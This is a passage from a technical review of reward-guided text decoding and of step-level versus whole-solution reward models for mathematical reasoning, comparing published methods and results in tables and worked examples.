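On the summaries, PARGS beat ARGS by 0.79 points and came close to PPO. ARGS takes the highest-scoring token while PARGS samples, so the fairer comparison is with the greedy version of PARGS, which beat ARGS by 0.49 points. The standard error was about 0.2 on each average. GPT-4 rated the PARGS summary better than the ARGS one 73% of the time.

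The other tasks gave weaker results. On HH-RLHF dialogues, where the reward model was about a twentieth of the generator's size, PARGS averaged −0.88, compared with −0.79 for DPO and 0.17 for best-of-10. Its lead over ARGS could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). GPT-4 preferred PARGS to DPO in only 27% of dialogues and rated 14% as ties. On English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered BLEU, the standard quality score, from 31.7 to 29.4, and greedy PARGS raised it to 33.2, but the error margins of about 3.5 points are larger than either change.

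Best-of-10, which scores only finished replies, did better than every guided method on UltraFeedback and on dialogue, but it takes more computation. Rashid and colleagues estimate that it adds nine times the generator's own computation. They estimate that scoring ten candidates per token adds 0.47 times the generator's computation when the generator is a 7-billion-parameter model and the scorer is small, and 4.3 times when the generator is small and the scorer is a similar size.

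### What a prefix score should mean

Mudgal and colleagues introduced controlled decoding in 2024. It scores a prefix with a value function, which gives the expected reward if the base model writes the rest. They train a network to predict this value by regression on the final scores of replies that the base model has completed.

Other definitions can rank the same prefixes differently. Suppose prefix A has a 0.1 probability of leading to a reply with reward 4 and otherwise leads to one with reward 0, while prefix B always leads to a reply with reward 1.

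| Meaning of the score | Prefix A | Prefix B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.4 | 1 | B |
| Soft value | log(0.1e⁴ + 0.9) ≈ 1.85 | 1 | A |
| Best possible reward | 4 | 1 | A |

Inherited labels also favour B in this example. If the dataset compares replies starting with A to replies starting with B, the A reply wins 10% of the time, so A's score ends up log 9 ≈ 2.2 points below B's.

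The right definition depends on how the text will be finished after the choice. If the base model will finish it once, without further guidance, B is better. If the model will finish it three times and keep the best reply, A's expected result is 4 × (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 1.08, and A is slightly better. A search that could examine every continuation would find the continuation of A that scores 4.

For reward-guided decoding with sampling, the usual aim is to draw whole replies from the base model's distribution reweighted by exp(βr), where β is the strength of the reward. PPO training with a penalty for departing from the base model has the same target. To reach that target exactly, the decoding rule at the start of this section needs w = β and, as its prefix score, the soft value at strength β:

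V_β = (1/β) log E[ exp(β r) | x, y + v ].

This score approaches the expected reward as β goes to zero and the best possible reward as β grows. In the example, A scores higher than B once β exceeds about 0.51, so a developer who has chosen the soft value still has to match the scorer to the strength β in use.

Computing the soft value exactly would require summing over all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. PARGS avoids this sum. Rashid and colleagues prove that its next-token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two reweighted distributions, one for prefixes of length i and one for prefixes of length i − 1. These two do not in general come from one distribution over whole replies, so PARGS gives up having a single target, which Rashid and colleagues present as a tradeoff for fast decoding.

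### Scoring a prefix by its best continuation

In a follow-up paper, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, the same group (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argued for the best-case definition. They showed that both inherited labels and expected rewards can rank the opening of the best reply below another opening.

Their example for inherited labels is a dataset with three comparisons, in which the best reply beats a middling one and the middling one beats each of two poor ones. The best reply and both poor ones share a prefix that the middling reply lacks. That prefix wins only one comparison in three, so it scores lower than the middling reply's prefix, although it can lead to the best reply. Their example for controlled decoding is a prefix that the base model continues to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability. Its expected reward is 0, so it scores lower than a prefix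 that always leads to 4, although it can lead to 6.

Rashid and colleagues object to expected rewards because these rewards depend on the base model, the model that guidance is supposed to improve. The objection is persuasive if the guided decoder can later reliably pick the continuation worth 6. A decoder that can't distinguish the two continuations in time will average 0 from that prefix and would have done better with the certain 4.

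Their method, FaRMA, trains a scorer to satisfy

V(y[1..i]) = max over v of V(y[1..i] + v),

so that a prefix is worth as much as its best one-token extension. Applied repeatedly, this carries the score of the best finished reply back to the first token. Training alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on whole replies and a squared penalty on the difference between the two sides of the equation. To make the maximum affordable, the network outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary in one pass. This also speeds up decoding, since ARGS and PARGS call the reward model once per candidate.

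The table gives total generation times and average rewards from a separate reward model that scores whole replies. CARDS scores text one segment at a time instead of one token at a time.

| Method | Summaries: reward | Minutes | Dialogue: reward | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
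| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |
| PPO | 2.05 | 2 | 1.92 | 2 |

FaRMA matched the trained generators on summaries and was about six times as fast as ARGS and PARGS. No version combines the new architecture with a different target, so FaRMA's higher reward may come from the best-case target, the architecture or both. The dialogue test used only 50 prompts and had standard errors of up to 0.22, so the differences among the top five methods could be due to chance.

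PARGS led ARGS by only 0.10 points on summaries here, compared with 0.79 in the 2024 experiment, which used different models. So the harm from training only on whole replies varies a good deal between cases. Controlled decoding scored below ARGS on all four tasks in the two tables, although its scorer was trained on prefixes and the ARGS scorer was not. Rashid and colleagues ran this rival method themselves and may not have shown it at its best, but the results are still evidence that training on prefixes doesn't guarantee better guidance.

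The best-case target can also produce overestimates in practice. Rashid and colleagues prove that an ideally trained FaRMA scorer never ranks the best reply's prefix below another prefix, but a real network makes errors, and taking a maximum tends to select estimates that are too high. If 1,000 possible next tokens all had a true value of 0 and the network's errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest estimate would average about 1.6. The equation above would then pass that overestimate back to earlier prefixes.

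### Whole-reply scorers at the end of a segment

Some researchers draw a more favourable conclusion about reward models trained on whole replies. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, find that such models stay accurate on unfinished text if the text stops at a natural break. Their method, CARDS, works as follows:

1. Generate tokens until the language model becomes unsure of the next one, as measured by the entropy of its probabilities. Language models tend to be confident within a phrase and unsure where a new one begins, so this usually marks the end of a segment.
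2. Score the prompt and all the text so far with an ordinary reward model.
3. Keep the new segment if the score r reaches a threshold τ. Otherwise keep it with probability exp((r − τ)/β), or discard it and generate another.

With β = 0.7, a segment that falls half a point short is accepted 49% of the time. *TreeBoN* (2024), which describes a related tree search, notes that CARDS relies on the assumption that high-reward, semantically complete prefixes lead to high-reward replies.

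Li and colleagues support the assumption with measurements on HH-RLHF. Comparing replies was more accurate with prefixes that ended at these breaks than with prefixes of fixed length, and the scores of these prefixes correlated more strongly with the score of the whole reply. Part of this correlation may come from differences between prompts, which don't help a decoder.

They also suggest that the reward model approximates the value function at such breaks. Their finding that longer prefixes scored higher on average counts against this as a claim about absolute scores, because the average value of the base model's own prefixes equals the average final reward at every length. CARDS compares each prefix's score with a threshold, which has to rise as the text gets longer because of this drift.

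The results are favourable on the whole. For 100 replies from LLaMA-7B, CARDS took 76 minutes, compared with 235 for best-of-20 and 239 for ARGS. The next table gives average rewards from the model that guided the decoding and from a second reward model that had no part in it, along with GPT-4's ratings out of 10:

| Generator and method | Guiding reward model | Second reward model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
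| LLaMA-7B, unguided | 5.80 | 1.58 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA-7B, PPO | 6.10 | 3.67 | 5.76 |
| LLaMA-7B, ARGS | 7.85 | 2.94 | 5.82 |
| LLaMA-7B, CARDS | 8.30 | 3.89 | 6.28 |
| Mistral-7B, unguided | 5.05 | 6.05 | 7.05 |
| Mistral-7B, PPO | 6.59 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Mistral-7B, ARGS | 8.85 | 2.05 | 7.57 |
| Mistral-7B, CARDS | 12.49 | 6.14 | 7.65 |

With LLaMA-7B, CARDS beat ARGS and PPO on all three measures. RAIN, in which the language model evaluates its own unfinished text, scored higher than CARDS on the second reward model (4.50) but did worse on the other two measures. With Mistral-7B, CARDS raised the guiding model's score by more than 7 points but the second model's by only 0.09, so most of the gain was specific to the guiding model. ARGS, which scores text after every token, fell 4 points below unguided text on the second model. GPT-4 rated both CARDS and ARGS above unguided text.

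Ending segments at a sensible place seems to matter more than the entropy rule itself. When Li and colleagues ended each segment at a full stop instead, the guiding model's score rose from 12.17 to 13.44 and GPT-4's rating from 7.66 to 7.80. The longer segments required 55% more calls to the language model.

### Arbitrary in theory, useful in practice

These results are compatible with the theorem, which shows that the training loss permits arbitrary prefix scores, not that training will produce them. The theorem treats the reward model as a table with a separate entry for each text, so a prefix's score can take any value without changing the others. But a neural network computes all its scores with the same weights, so changing its score for one prefix usually changes its scores for similar texts, including finished replies on which the loss does depend.

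Many prefixes resemble finished replies. The first two sentences of a five-sentence answer could often stand as a short answer, and preference datasets contain short answers. A prefix that stops mid-word or mid-clause has no counterpart in the training data, which would explain why whole-reply models do better at the end of a segment.

Most reward models also start from a pretrained language model, whose internal features already help to predict how a text will continue. To output zero until a reply is finished, the network would have to detect the end of the reply and suppress its score everywhere else. The loss neither rewards nor penalises this extra computation, so a developer has to test each reward model on prefixes before relying on it to score them.

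Training can also impose some of this regularity directly. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, start from the fact that a prefix's expected reward is the average of the expected rewards after each possible next token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the next token has probability 0.95, adding that token can change the expected reward by at most 0.05. They therefore add a second loss that gives every prefix its reply's label and pushes neighbouring prefixes towards similar scores, more strongly when the token between them is probable.

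In this experiment, learning to score prefixes did not reduce overall accuracy on finished replies. On RewardBench, a benchmark of reply pairs, the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter reward model trained on 40,000 pairs rose from 73.0% to 75.8%. Its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 48.2% on difficult chat prompts but fell from 96.6% to 95.0% on ordinary chat. DiNa-LRM, the image scorer trained at many noise levels, showed a similar benefit.

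### Harm classifiers that read along

Services that screen replies for harmful content must also choose between scoring partial and complete text. A classifier that needs the whole reply can't approve any of it until the generator has finished. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token reply would keep the user waiting 10 seconds. A streaming classifier checks the text as it appears and can stop the reply partway. If it checks every 25 tokens, the service holds back only half a second of text at a time. The Qwen3Guard family of safety classifiers includes a streaming version.

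A classifier's score for a prefix may report whether the text so far is harmful or forecast whether it will become harmful. The prefix contains enough information to answer the first question. Stopping replies based on a forecast can prevent harmful text from appearing, but it will sometimes block a reply that would have stayed harmless. If 10% of the replies with a given opening turn harmful, stopping all of them after that opening blocks nine harmless replies for each harmful one.

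If every prefix of a reply inherits the full reply's label, the classifier learns to predict whether the reply will become harmful, because even an innocent first sentence is labeled harmful when the full reply is. Such openings can help it predict this. Zhou and colleagues cite safety research in which phrases like "Sure, here is a detailed guide" often precede dangerous answers to harmful requests. The same phrase can also begin a harmless answer about gardening, so the classifier also needs the prompt as input. Training a classifier to detect harm already present requires labels that show where in the reply the harm begins.

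Repeated checks also give a streaming classifier more chances to be wrong. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless reply and the errors are independent, twenty checks have an 18% chance of flagging it at least once. Successive prefixes share most of their text, so their errors tend to coincide, and the actual rate would lie between 1% and 18%. Requiring two alarms in a row lowers the rate, but in this example it lets another 25 tokens through, or adds another half second of waiting, before the service can act.

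## Step scores and whole-solution scores in mathematical reasoning

A score for one step of a mathematical solution may report on the work so far or forecast the result, like a harm classifier's score for an unfinished reply. After t steps on a problem x, the two quantities are

c_t = P( steps 1 to t contain no error | x, steps 1 to t ),

v_t = P( the finished solution has the right answer | x, steps 1 to t ).

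If the generator solves only one in ten hard problems of a given type, a first step that correctly restates the question has a c_1 close to 1 but a v_1 of only 0.1. After an error such as 7 × 8 = 54, c_t drops to 0, but v_t may still be 0.7 if the generator usually corrects its errors.

The usual names for the scorers do not make this difference clear. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained an outcome reward model (ORM) of the original design, with the solution's outcome as the label after every step, so it learns v_t. They trained their process reward model (PRM) on labels for whether the steps so far were correct, so it learns c_t. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) instead defines an ORM as a model that takes a complete response as input. *Do We Need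 to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) separates the kind of label from the kind of scorer, because developers can train a step scorer on outcome labels alone.

### Where step labels come from

PRM800K is a widely used set of 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected it for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). The problems come from MATH, a set of competition questions, and a version of GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. Neutral covered steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea.

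Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, labelling solutions selected this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaces the labellers with repeated completion. A language model finishes the solution several times from each step, and a program checks the final answers. Under hard labelling, a step counts as correct if at least one completion succeeds, while the soft label is the share that succeed. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses this procedure with 15 solutions per problem and eight completions per step. If each solution has ten steps, that takes 1,200 completions per problem. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes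 tree search as a more efficient way to generate such labels.

Labels based only on final answers take the least work to collect. Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, grade-school word problems whose answers are all integers, so a program can check them by comparing strings. Their ORM could learn from 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 problems, roughly 680,000 in total, while their human labels covered 1,560 solutions. The program checks the answer exactly but does not check the reasoning. Annotators found a wrong step in 11.4% of the right-answer solutions chosen by majority voting.

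### Why completion labels depend on the completing model

A completion label measures v_t for the model that does the completing. The hard version makes the label positive if at least one completion reaches the correct answer, and negative otherwise. Suppose a step contains an error, but the completing model repairs it and reaches the answer 30% of the time. With eight completions, the step gets a positive label with probability 1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94%. If a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that the model reaches the answer from there only 5% of the time, the step gets a negative label with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 66%. A stronger model that succeeds half the time would give the same correct step a positive label 99.6% of the time.

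This dependence is useful for search as long as the completing model is also the generator, but it is a flaw when the goal is to locate errors. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a completion score reflects what happens after a step instead of whether the step itself is correct.

Researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team tried to correct such labels in their 2025 study of PRM training. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Qwen team labelled examples automatically in two ways, from completions and from a stronger model's judgements, and kept only the examples on which the two agreed.

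Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that a language model checking a solution with access to the reference answer tends to accept flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and reject sound ones when it is wrong. They had a model check each solution 16 times without the reference answer and took a majority vote on every step. The votes matched the researchers' own annotations on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

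### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, compared the two kinds of supervision by generating 96 solutions to each GSM8K test problem and letting each scorer choose. The choice used weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer. These are the results for a generator fine-tuned on human-written solutions:

| Method of choice | Wrong final answer | Right answer, but a wrong step |
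|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The PRM's lead in final answers is about nine problems out of 1,319. The comparison also mixes the two forms of supervision, because Uesato and colleagues initialised the PRM with the ORM's parameters before training it on the small human-labelled set. The third column is even less certain, because the ORM's error rate ranged from 0.6% to 8.3% depending on whether both annotators had to agree on a mistake.

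The ORM's outputs agreed more closely with the labels for correct steps than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to the dataset. In short word problems, an arithmetic error usually makes the final answer wrong, so c_t and v_t are close.

Six months later, Lightman and colleagues found that the PRM clearly outperformed the ORM. Their large PRM selected a correct solution from many candidates for 78.2% of 500 MATH test problems, and its lead over the ORM grew with the number of candidates. They attribute the different result to a more capable base model, far more human feedback and harder problems.

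The two large scorers in "Let's Verify Step by Step" learned from different solutions, so the paper also reports a controlled test with smaller models. Three sets of scorers learned from the same solutions, one with step labels from the large PRM, one with whole-solution labels from the same PRM, and one with labels from final-answer checking. When choosing the best of 500 solutions, the scorers trained on step labels did best at every training set size. Whole-solution labels from the PRM worked better than answer checking, which suggests that right answers reached by wrong reasoning had harmed the ordinary ORM. The rest of the gap arises because step labels show where the error is and whole-solution labels do not.

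Lightman and colleagues also tested transfer to new subjects, using 234 questions from calculus, chemistry, physics and competition-mathematics exams that appeared after the base model's training data was compiled. Choosing among 100 solutions, the PRM solved 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The PRM led the ORM by 18 points in calculus, 11 in chemistry, 9 in physics and 4 in competition problems. The overall gap between the PRM and the ORM is about two standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples. The same generator produced both the test and training solutions, so the test does not measure transfer to new generators.

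### Harder problems

ProcessBench tests whether a scorer can locate errors. According to Rahman and colleagues, it contains 3,400 expert-annotated solutions by 12 language models to problems ranging from GSM8K to olympiad level. The scorer must identify the earliest wrong step or conclude that all steps are correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a scorer that accepts almost everything gets a low score. For example, a scorer that accepts 95% of the correct solutions but finds the first error in only 4% of the flawed ones gets an F1 of 7.7.

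Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, list results for scorers with different kinds of labels:

| Scorer and labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, completions (Math-Shepherd) | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, people (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, completions and a stronger model | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
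| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted only | 52.1 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 |

The first two scorers have base models of the same family and size. They perform similarly on grade-school problems, but the one trained on completion labels nearly fails on the hardest set. This gap is expected if the completing model often fails to reach the right answer from correct steps on hard problems, as in the 66% example above. The two training sets also differ in their problems and in the models that generated the solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

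The Qwen team's scorer does much better on every set, though it is ten times as large. The general reasoning model in the last row was not trained as a scorer, but it beats the scorer trained on PRM800K labels on every set except GSM8K. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that the original ProcessBench study likewise found that existing PRMs usually failed to generalise beyond GSM8K and MATH and trailed prompted language models.

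### Combining step scores

To choose among finished solutions, a PRM's step scores have to become one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them. If each score q_t is the probability that step t is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product is exactly the probability that the whole solution is correct:

P( no errors ) = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_T.

The formula for combining step scores can change which solution ranks higher. If one solution has twenty steps scored 0.95 each and another has three steps scored 0.80 each, their products are 0.36 and 0.51, so the shorter solution ranks higher. Under the minimum or the average, the longer solution ranks higher, with 0.95 against 0.80.

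If these conditional scores are well calibrated, their product correctly gives the probability that a solution has no errors, and the short solution really is more likely to be error-free. But a network may output 0.95 for every routine line, however likely the line is to be correct. The product then penalises solutions for their layout, falling from 0.36 to 0.13 if the same work is written in 40 short lines instead of 20 long ones. The minimum avoids this penalty, but a single line wrongly scored low can give a good solution a low score.

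Other kinds of step score should not be multiplied together. If each score is c_t, the probability that all steps so far are correct, the last score already covers the whole solution, and multiplying would count uncertainty about early steps repeatedly. The same holds for v_t. If a solution has an even chance of success after each of three steps, its final value is 0.5, but multiplying the three values would give 0.125.

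The rule for comparing whole solutions varies from paper to paper. Gan and colleagues use the last step's score, while Fan and colleagues discard solutions that their scorer predicts will have a wrong answer, then choose the remaining solution with the highest average step score. A difference between two PRMs' published results may therefore come partly from the rule used.

### Solutions by other generators

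In best-of-N, step scorers and whole-solution scorers both receive a finished solution, whereas in Guo and colleagues' comparison on images, only the ORM received finished outputs. A scorer trained on one model's solutions may misjudge another model's, so the distribution shift that matters here is a change of generator.

*TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GSM8K with solutions by Mistral-7B, a model that did not supply the scorers' training data. Choosing among 128 solutions, the ORM reached 69.3%, the ordinary PRM 71.3%, and a third scorer, also called TDRM, 73.2%. TDRM is trained with temporal-difference learning, in which the target for each step includes the scorer's own score for later steps. This makes neighbouring scores more consistent.

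Jia and colleagues tested one scorer on solutions from three generators. They trained the 7-billion-parameter scorer on Math-Shepherd's completion labels and used it to choose among 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. It beat majority voting by 10.4 points on solutions by Mistral-7B and by 2.2 points on those by Llama-3.1-8B, but did 1.0 point worse on those by Qwen2.5-7B. The shrinking advantage may reflect the generators' strength rather than distribution shift. Qwen2.5-7B is the strongest of the three, so its most common answer is more often right and its remaining errors may be harder to spot.

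Gan and colleagues compared scorers on six generators, the broadest of these tests. The figures are the percentage of MATH problems solved, averaged over best-of-8, 16, 32, 64 and 128:

| Scorer | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one sample | 43.6 | 69.0 | 65.8 | 77.4 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Step labels (PRM800K) | 57.2 | 74.6 | 76.0 | 80.8 | 79.9 | 46.0 |
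| Final answers | 60.5 | 75.5 | 77.9 | 84.1 | 83.2 | 62.4 |
| The Qwen team's PRM, 7B | 60.6 | 77.1 | 79.9 | 83.5 | 82.4 | 61.0 |
| RSP, both kinds of label | 61.2 | 76.1 | 78.3 | 84.1 | 83.3 | 63.3 |

The "final answers" scorer is what Uesato and colleagues called an ORM, with the outcome as the target at every step. It beat the scorer trained on PRM800K labels on every generator, the opposite of Lightman and colleagues' result. This does not show that outcome labels are better in themselves, because the training data also differed. The outcome data were newer solutions from a separate collection, whose developers had used a language model to filter out doubtful examples, while PRM800K holds only GPT-4's solutions from 2023.

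### Reasoning that corrects itself

The last generator in the table learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes long solutions and often goes back to correct them. On this generator, the outcome-trained scorer led the step-trained one by 16.4 points, compared with 0.9 to 3.3 points on the other five. Choosing among this generator's solutions with the step-trained scorer was worse than taking a single sample.

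Gan and colleagues connect this weakness with PRM800K's labelling rule. Because labels stop at the first error, a scorer never learns that a later step may correct it. An early error that is later corrected doesn't make the final answer wrong. Multiplying the step scores or taking their minimum worsens the problem, since one corrected error with a score of 0.05 keeps the whole solution's score at or below 0.05.

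Their own scorer, Reasoning State Propagation (RSP), estimates two probabilities for each step. The break probability α_t is the chance that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and the repair probability β_t is the chance that it fixes an existing error. If p_t is the probability that no unresolved error remains after step t, then

p_t = p_(t−1) (1 − α_t) + (1 − p_(t−1)) β_t.

If p is 0.9 and the next step looks wrong, with α = 0.8 and β = 0, the score falls to 0.18. If the following step seems to correct the mistake, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.7, the score rises to 0.18 × 0.95 + 0.82 × 0.7 ≈ 0.75. If every β is zero, the formula reduces to Lightman and colleagues' product.

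The repair term accounts for only part of RSP's result. Setting it to zero lowered the average over the six generators from 74.4 to 73.6, while leaving out the outcome labels lowered it to 72.0. Oddly, the DeepSeek-distilled generator solved fewer problems with one sample than the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B, possibly because a length limit cut off its longer solutions. If so, this would be a simpler explanation for part of the step-trained scorer's failure, because a solution that breaks off before the answer may contain no wrong step.

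Models that score finished solutions also have trouble with the output of reasoning models. In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) generated 64 solutions to each of 256 competition problems with QwQ-32B, another model that reasons at length. Voting weighted by scores from Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a leading ORM, solved 66.8% of the problems, compared with 68.4% for plain majority voting. At least one of the 64 solutions was right for 85.2% of the problems, so a better scorer could have raised accuracy well above both figures.

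Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the ORM's result to a mismatch between its training data and these solutions. The evidence is weak because the ORM's result differs from majority voting's by only four problems. All the scorers also received summaries that included backtracking, not the full solutions, so the test does not show how the ORM would handle the full text. QwQ did better when judging its own solutions, reaching 69.1% by rating them one at a time and 72.1% by comparing up to 16 at once.

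### Beam search on unfinished solutions

Beam search scores solutions before they are complete, which an intermediate scorer is trained to do but an ORM trained on finished solutions is not. Dropping weak candidates early saves computation, as it does with images.

In an early trial, Uesato and colleagues tried choosing after each step instead of at the end, and the share of wrong answers rose by one to two points. TDRM was more successful, with largest relative gains over an ORM of 6.6% in best-of-N and 23.7% in tree search. The two tests used different generators, but a larger gain in tree search would be expected if the ORM is less reliable on partial solutions.

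Gan and colleagues ran beam search with Qwen3 1.7B as the generator. The search kept four partial solutions and drew 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each. The table sets the results on MATH beside the best-of-N results for the same generator:

| Scorer | Best-of-N | Beam, 4 continuations | Beam, 8 | Beam, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels (PRM800K) | 76.0 | 62.3 | 59.8 | 61.4 |
| Final answers | 77.9 | 73.1 | 75.2 | 74.9 |
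| The Qwen team's PRM, 7B | 79.9 | 74.8 | 74.0 | 75.8 |
| RSP, both kinds of label | 78.3 | 76.0 | 78.6 | 79.8 |

The scorer trained on PRM800K labels was adequate for choosing among finished solutions, but beam search guided by it scored below the 65.8% the generator achieved with one sample. More continuations did not help. The difference between c_t and v_t may explain this. A step that restates a known fact is almost certainly correct, while a step that makes progress has some chance of being wrong. A search for the highest c_t therefore favours safe steps, and more continuations make such steps easier to find. The scorer trained on outcome labels estimates v_t, which rises only if a step makes success more likely.

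Even so, three of the four scorers did better in best-of-N than in any of the beam searches. Only RSP gained from searching step by step, and only with eight or more continuations. Mistakes do more harm in beam search because it cannot return to a prefix it has dropped. The table does not compare the methods at equal computation, since the best-of-N column averages results over 8 to 128 complete solutions.

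In ablations that removed one kind of label at a time, RSP averaged 59.7% with only step labels and 69.5% with only outcome labels, using beam search on MATH and Gaokao, a set of Chinese exam questions. With both kinds it averaged 72.2%. On ProcessBench, step labels alone did better than outcome labels alone, with an F1 of 58.3 against 56.2, and using both raised it to 65.8.

Locating errors is useful for more than search. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a teaching tool, where a right answer with a wrong explanation may mislead a student. An ORM cannot identify the wrong line because it outputs only one number per solution. Outcome scoring has the advantage when an exact checker is available. A program that verifies formal proofs can replace the ORM, although it cannot predict whether an unfinished proof will succeed.

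### Step-level skill from final answers alone

Training on outcomes can also teach a scorer to locate errors. Jia and colleagues start from the idea that a solution is wrong if at least one of its prefixes contains an error. Their scorer outputs an error probability p_t for each prefix and combines them into a prediction for the whole solution,

p = Σ_t w_t p_t, with w_t proportional to exp(p_t / α),

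where α here is a temperature. Training compares p with the outcome label only. A small α gives nearly all the weight to the most suspicious prefix, and a large one spreads it evenly.

Taking the maximum of the p_t failed because the scorer learned to make a useful prediction only at the last step and gave all earlier prefixes the same trivial score. Rashid and colleagues' theorem on reply scorers permits this behaviour, and here ordinary training produced it. The weighted sum prevents it by giving every prefix some influence on the loss.

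With a 7-billion-parameter model and Math-Shepherd's solutions, this method reached an average ProcessBench F1 of 40.2, compared with 27.8 for training on the completion labels. In a cleaner test, Jia and colleagues reduced PRM800K's human labels to one label per solution. At the best temperature, their scorer performed nearly as well as one trained on all the step labels. Unlike final-answer checking, these labels did not count a solution as correct if it reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, so the test was easier for the method.

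Fan and colleagues obtained a much larger effect with TIPS, in which a language model reads a solution, writes out its own reasoning, labels each step and then predicts whether the solution is correct. Reinforcement learning rewards the model only when that prediction is right. Training on 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's ProcessBench F1 from 60.3 to 85.2, above the 78.3 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. The gain depended on the written reasoning. When a related model had to output the labels directly, its F1 rose by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

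To explain the transfer, Fan and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much the written thoughts Z reveal about the true step labels Y:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

D is the true outcome, R is the model's internal representation before it starts to write, and P_e is the error rate of its predictions. H is entropy, H_b is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, and I is mutual information, all measured in bits. If the outcome is a coin flip (1 bit), the model's predictions are wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the steps fully determine the outcome (0 bits), then R must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps.

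However, the bound does not guarantee that the model can locate an error, because thoughts that reveal only that a mistake exists somewhere already satisfy it. Something like this happened with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose outcome predictions kept improving while its ProcessBench F1 peaked early and then fell. A version of the model first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not show this decline.

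TIPS also reads the whole solution, including the final answer, before it labels the first step. A conventional PRM reads from left to right, so its score for step 3 depends only on the first three steps. The ProcessBench results therefore show that TIPS can locate errors in finished solutions, but not how well it would judge the partial solutions in a beam search. Training raised the model's F1 by 25 points, but it improved the choice among finished solutions only slightly, from an average of 72.8% to 73.3% in best-of-8 over five sets of problems.

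The transfer was weaker outside mathematics. Fan and colleagues tested the method on AgentProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong action in the records of tool-using agents. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent may fail by omitting a necessary action, which leaves no clearly wrong step in the record.

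## Sampling methods that tolerate wrong intermediate scores

Training on noisy images, prefixes or step labels makes an intermediate scorer more accurate but never exact. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) change the search instead of the scorer. Their method, value-guided backtracking (VGB), can undo a step as well as add one. If the final score is exact, wrong intermediate scores slow VGB down but do not change the distribution it eventually samples from.

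### The reweighted target

VGB does not look for the single best output. It tries to draw each finished output y for a prompt x with probability

π*(y | x) = π(y | x) τ(x, y) / Z(x), with τ(x, y) = exp(β r(x, y)),

where π is the generator, r the final score, β the strength of the reward and Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the requirement is a yes-or-no rule, τ is 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest, so the target is the generator's own distribution restricted to valid outputs.

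The simplest exact method generates finished outputs and accepts each with probability proportional to τ. It needs no intermediate scorer, but it takes too many attempts to be practical for long outputs. If each of 50 tokens has an even chance of breaking a rule, only one attempt in 2⁵⁰ succeeds.

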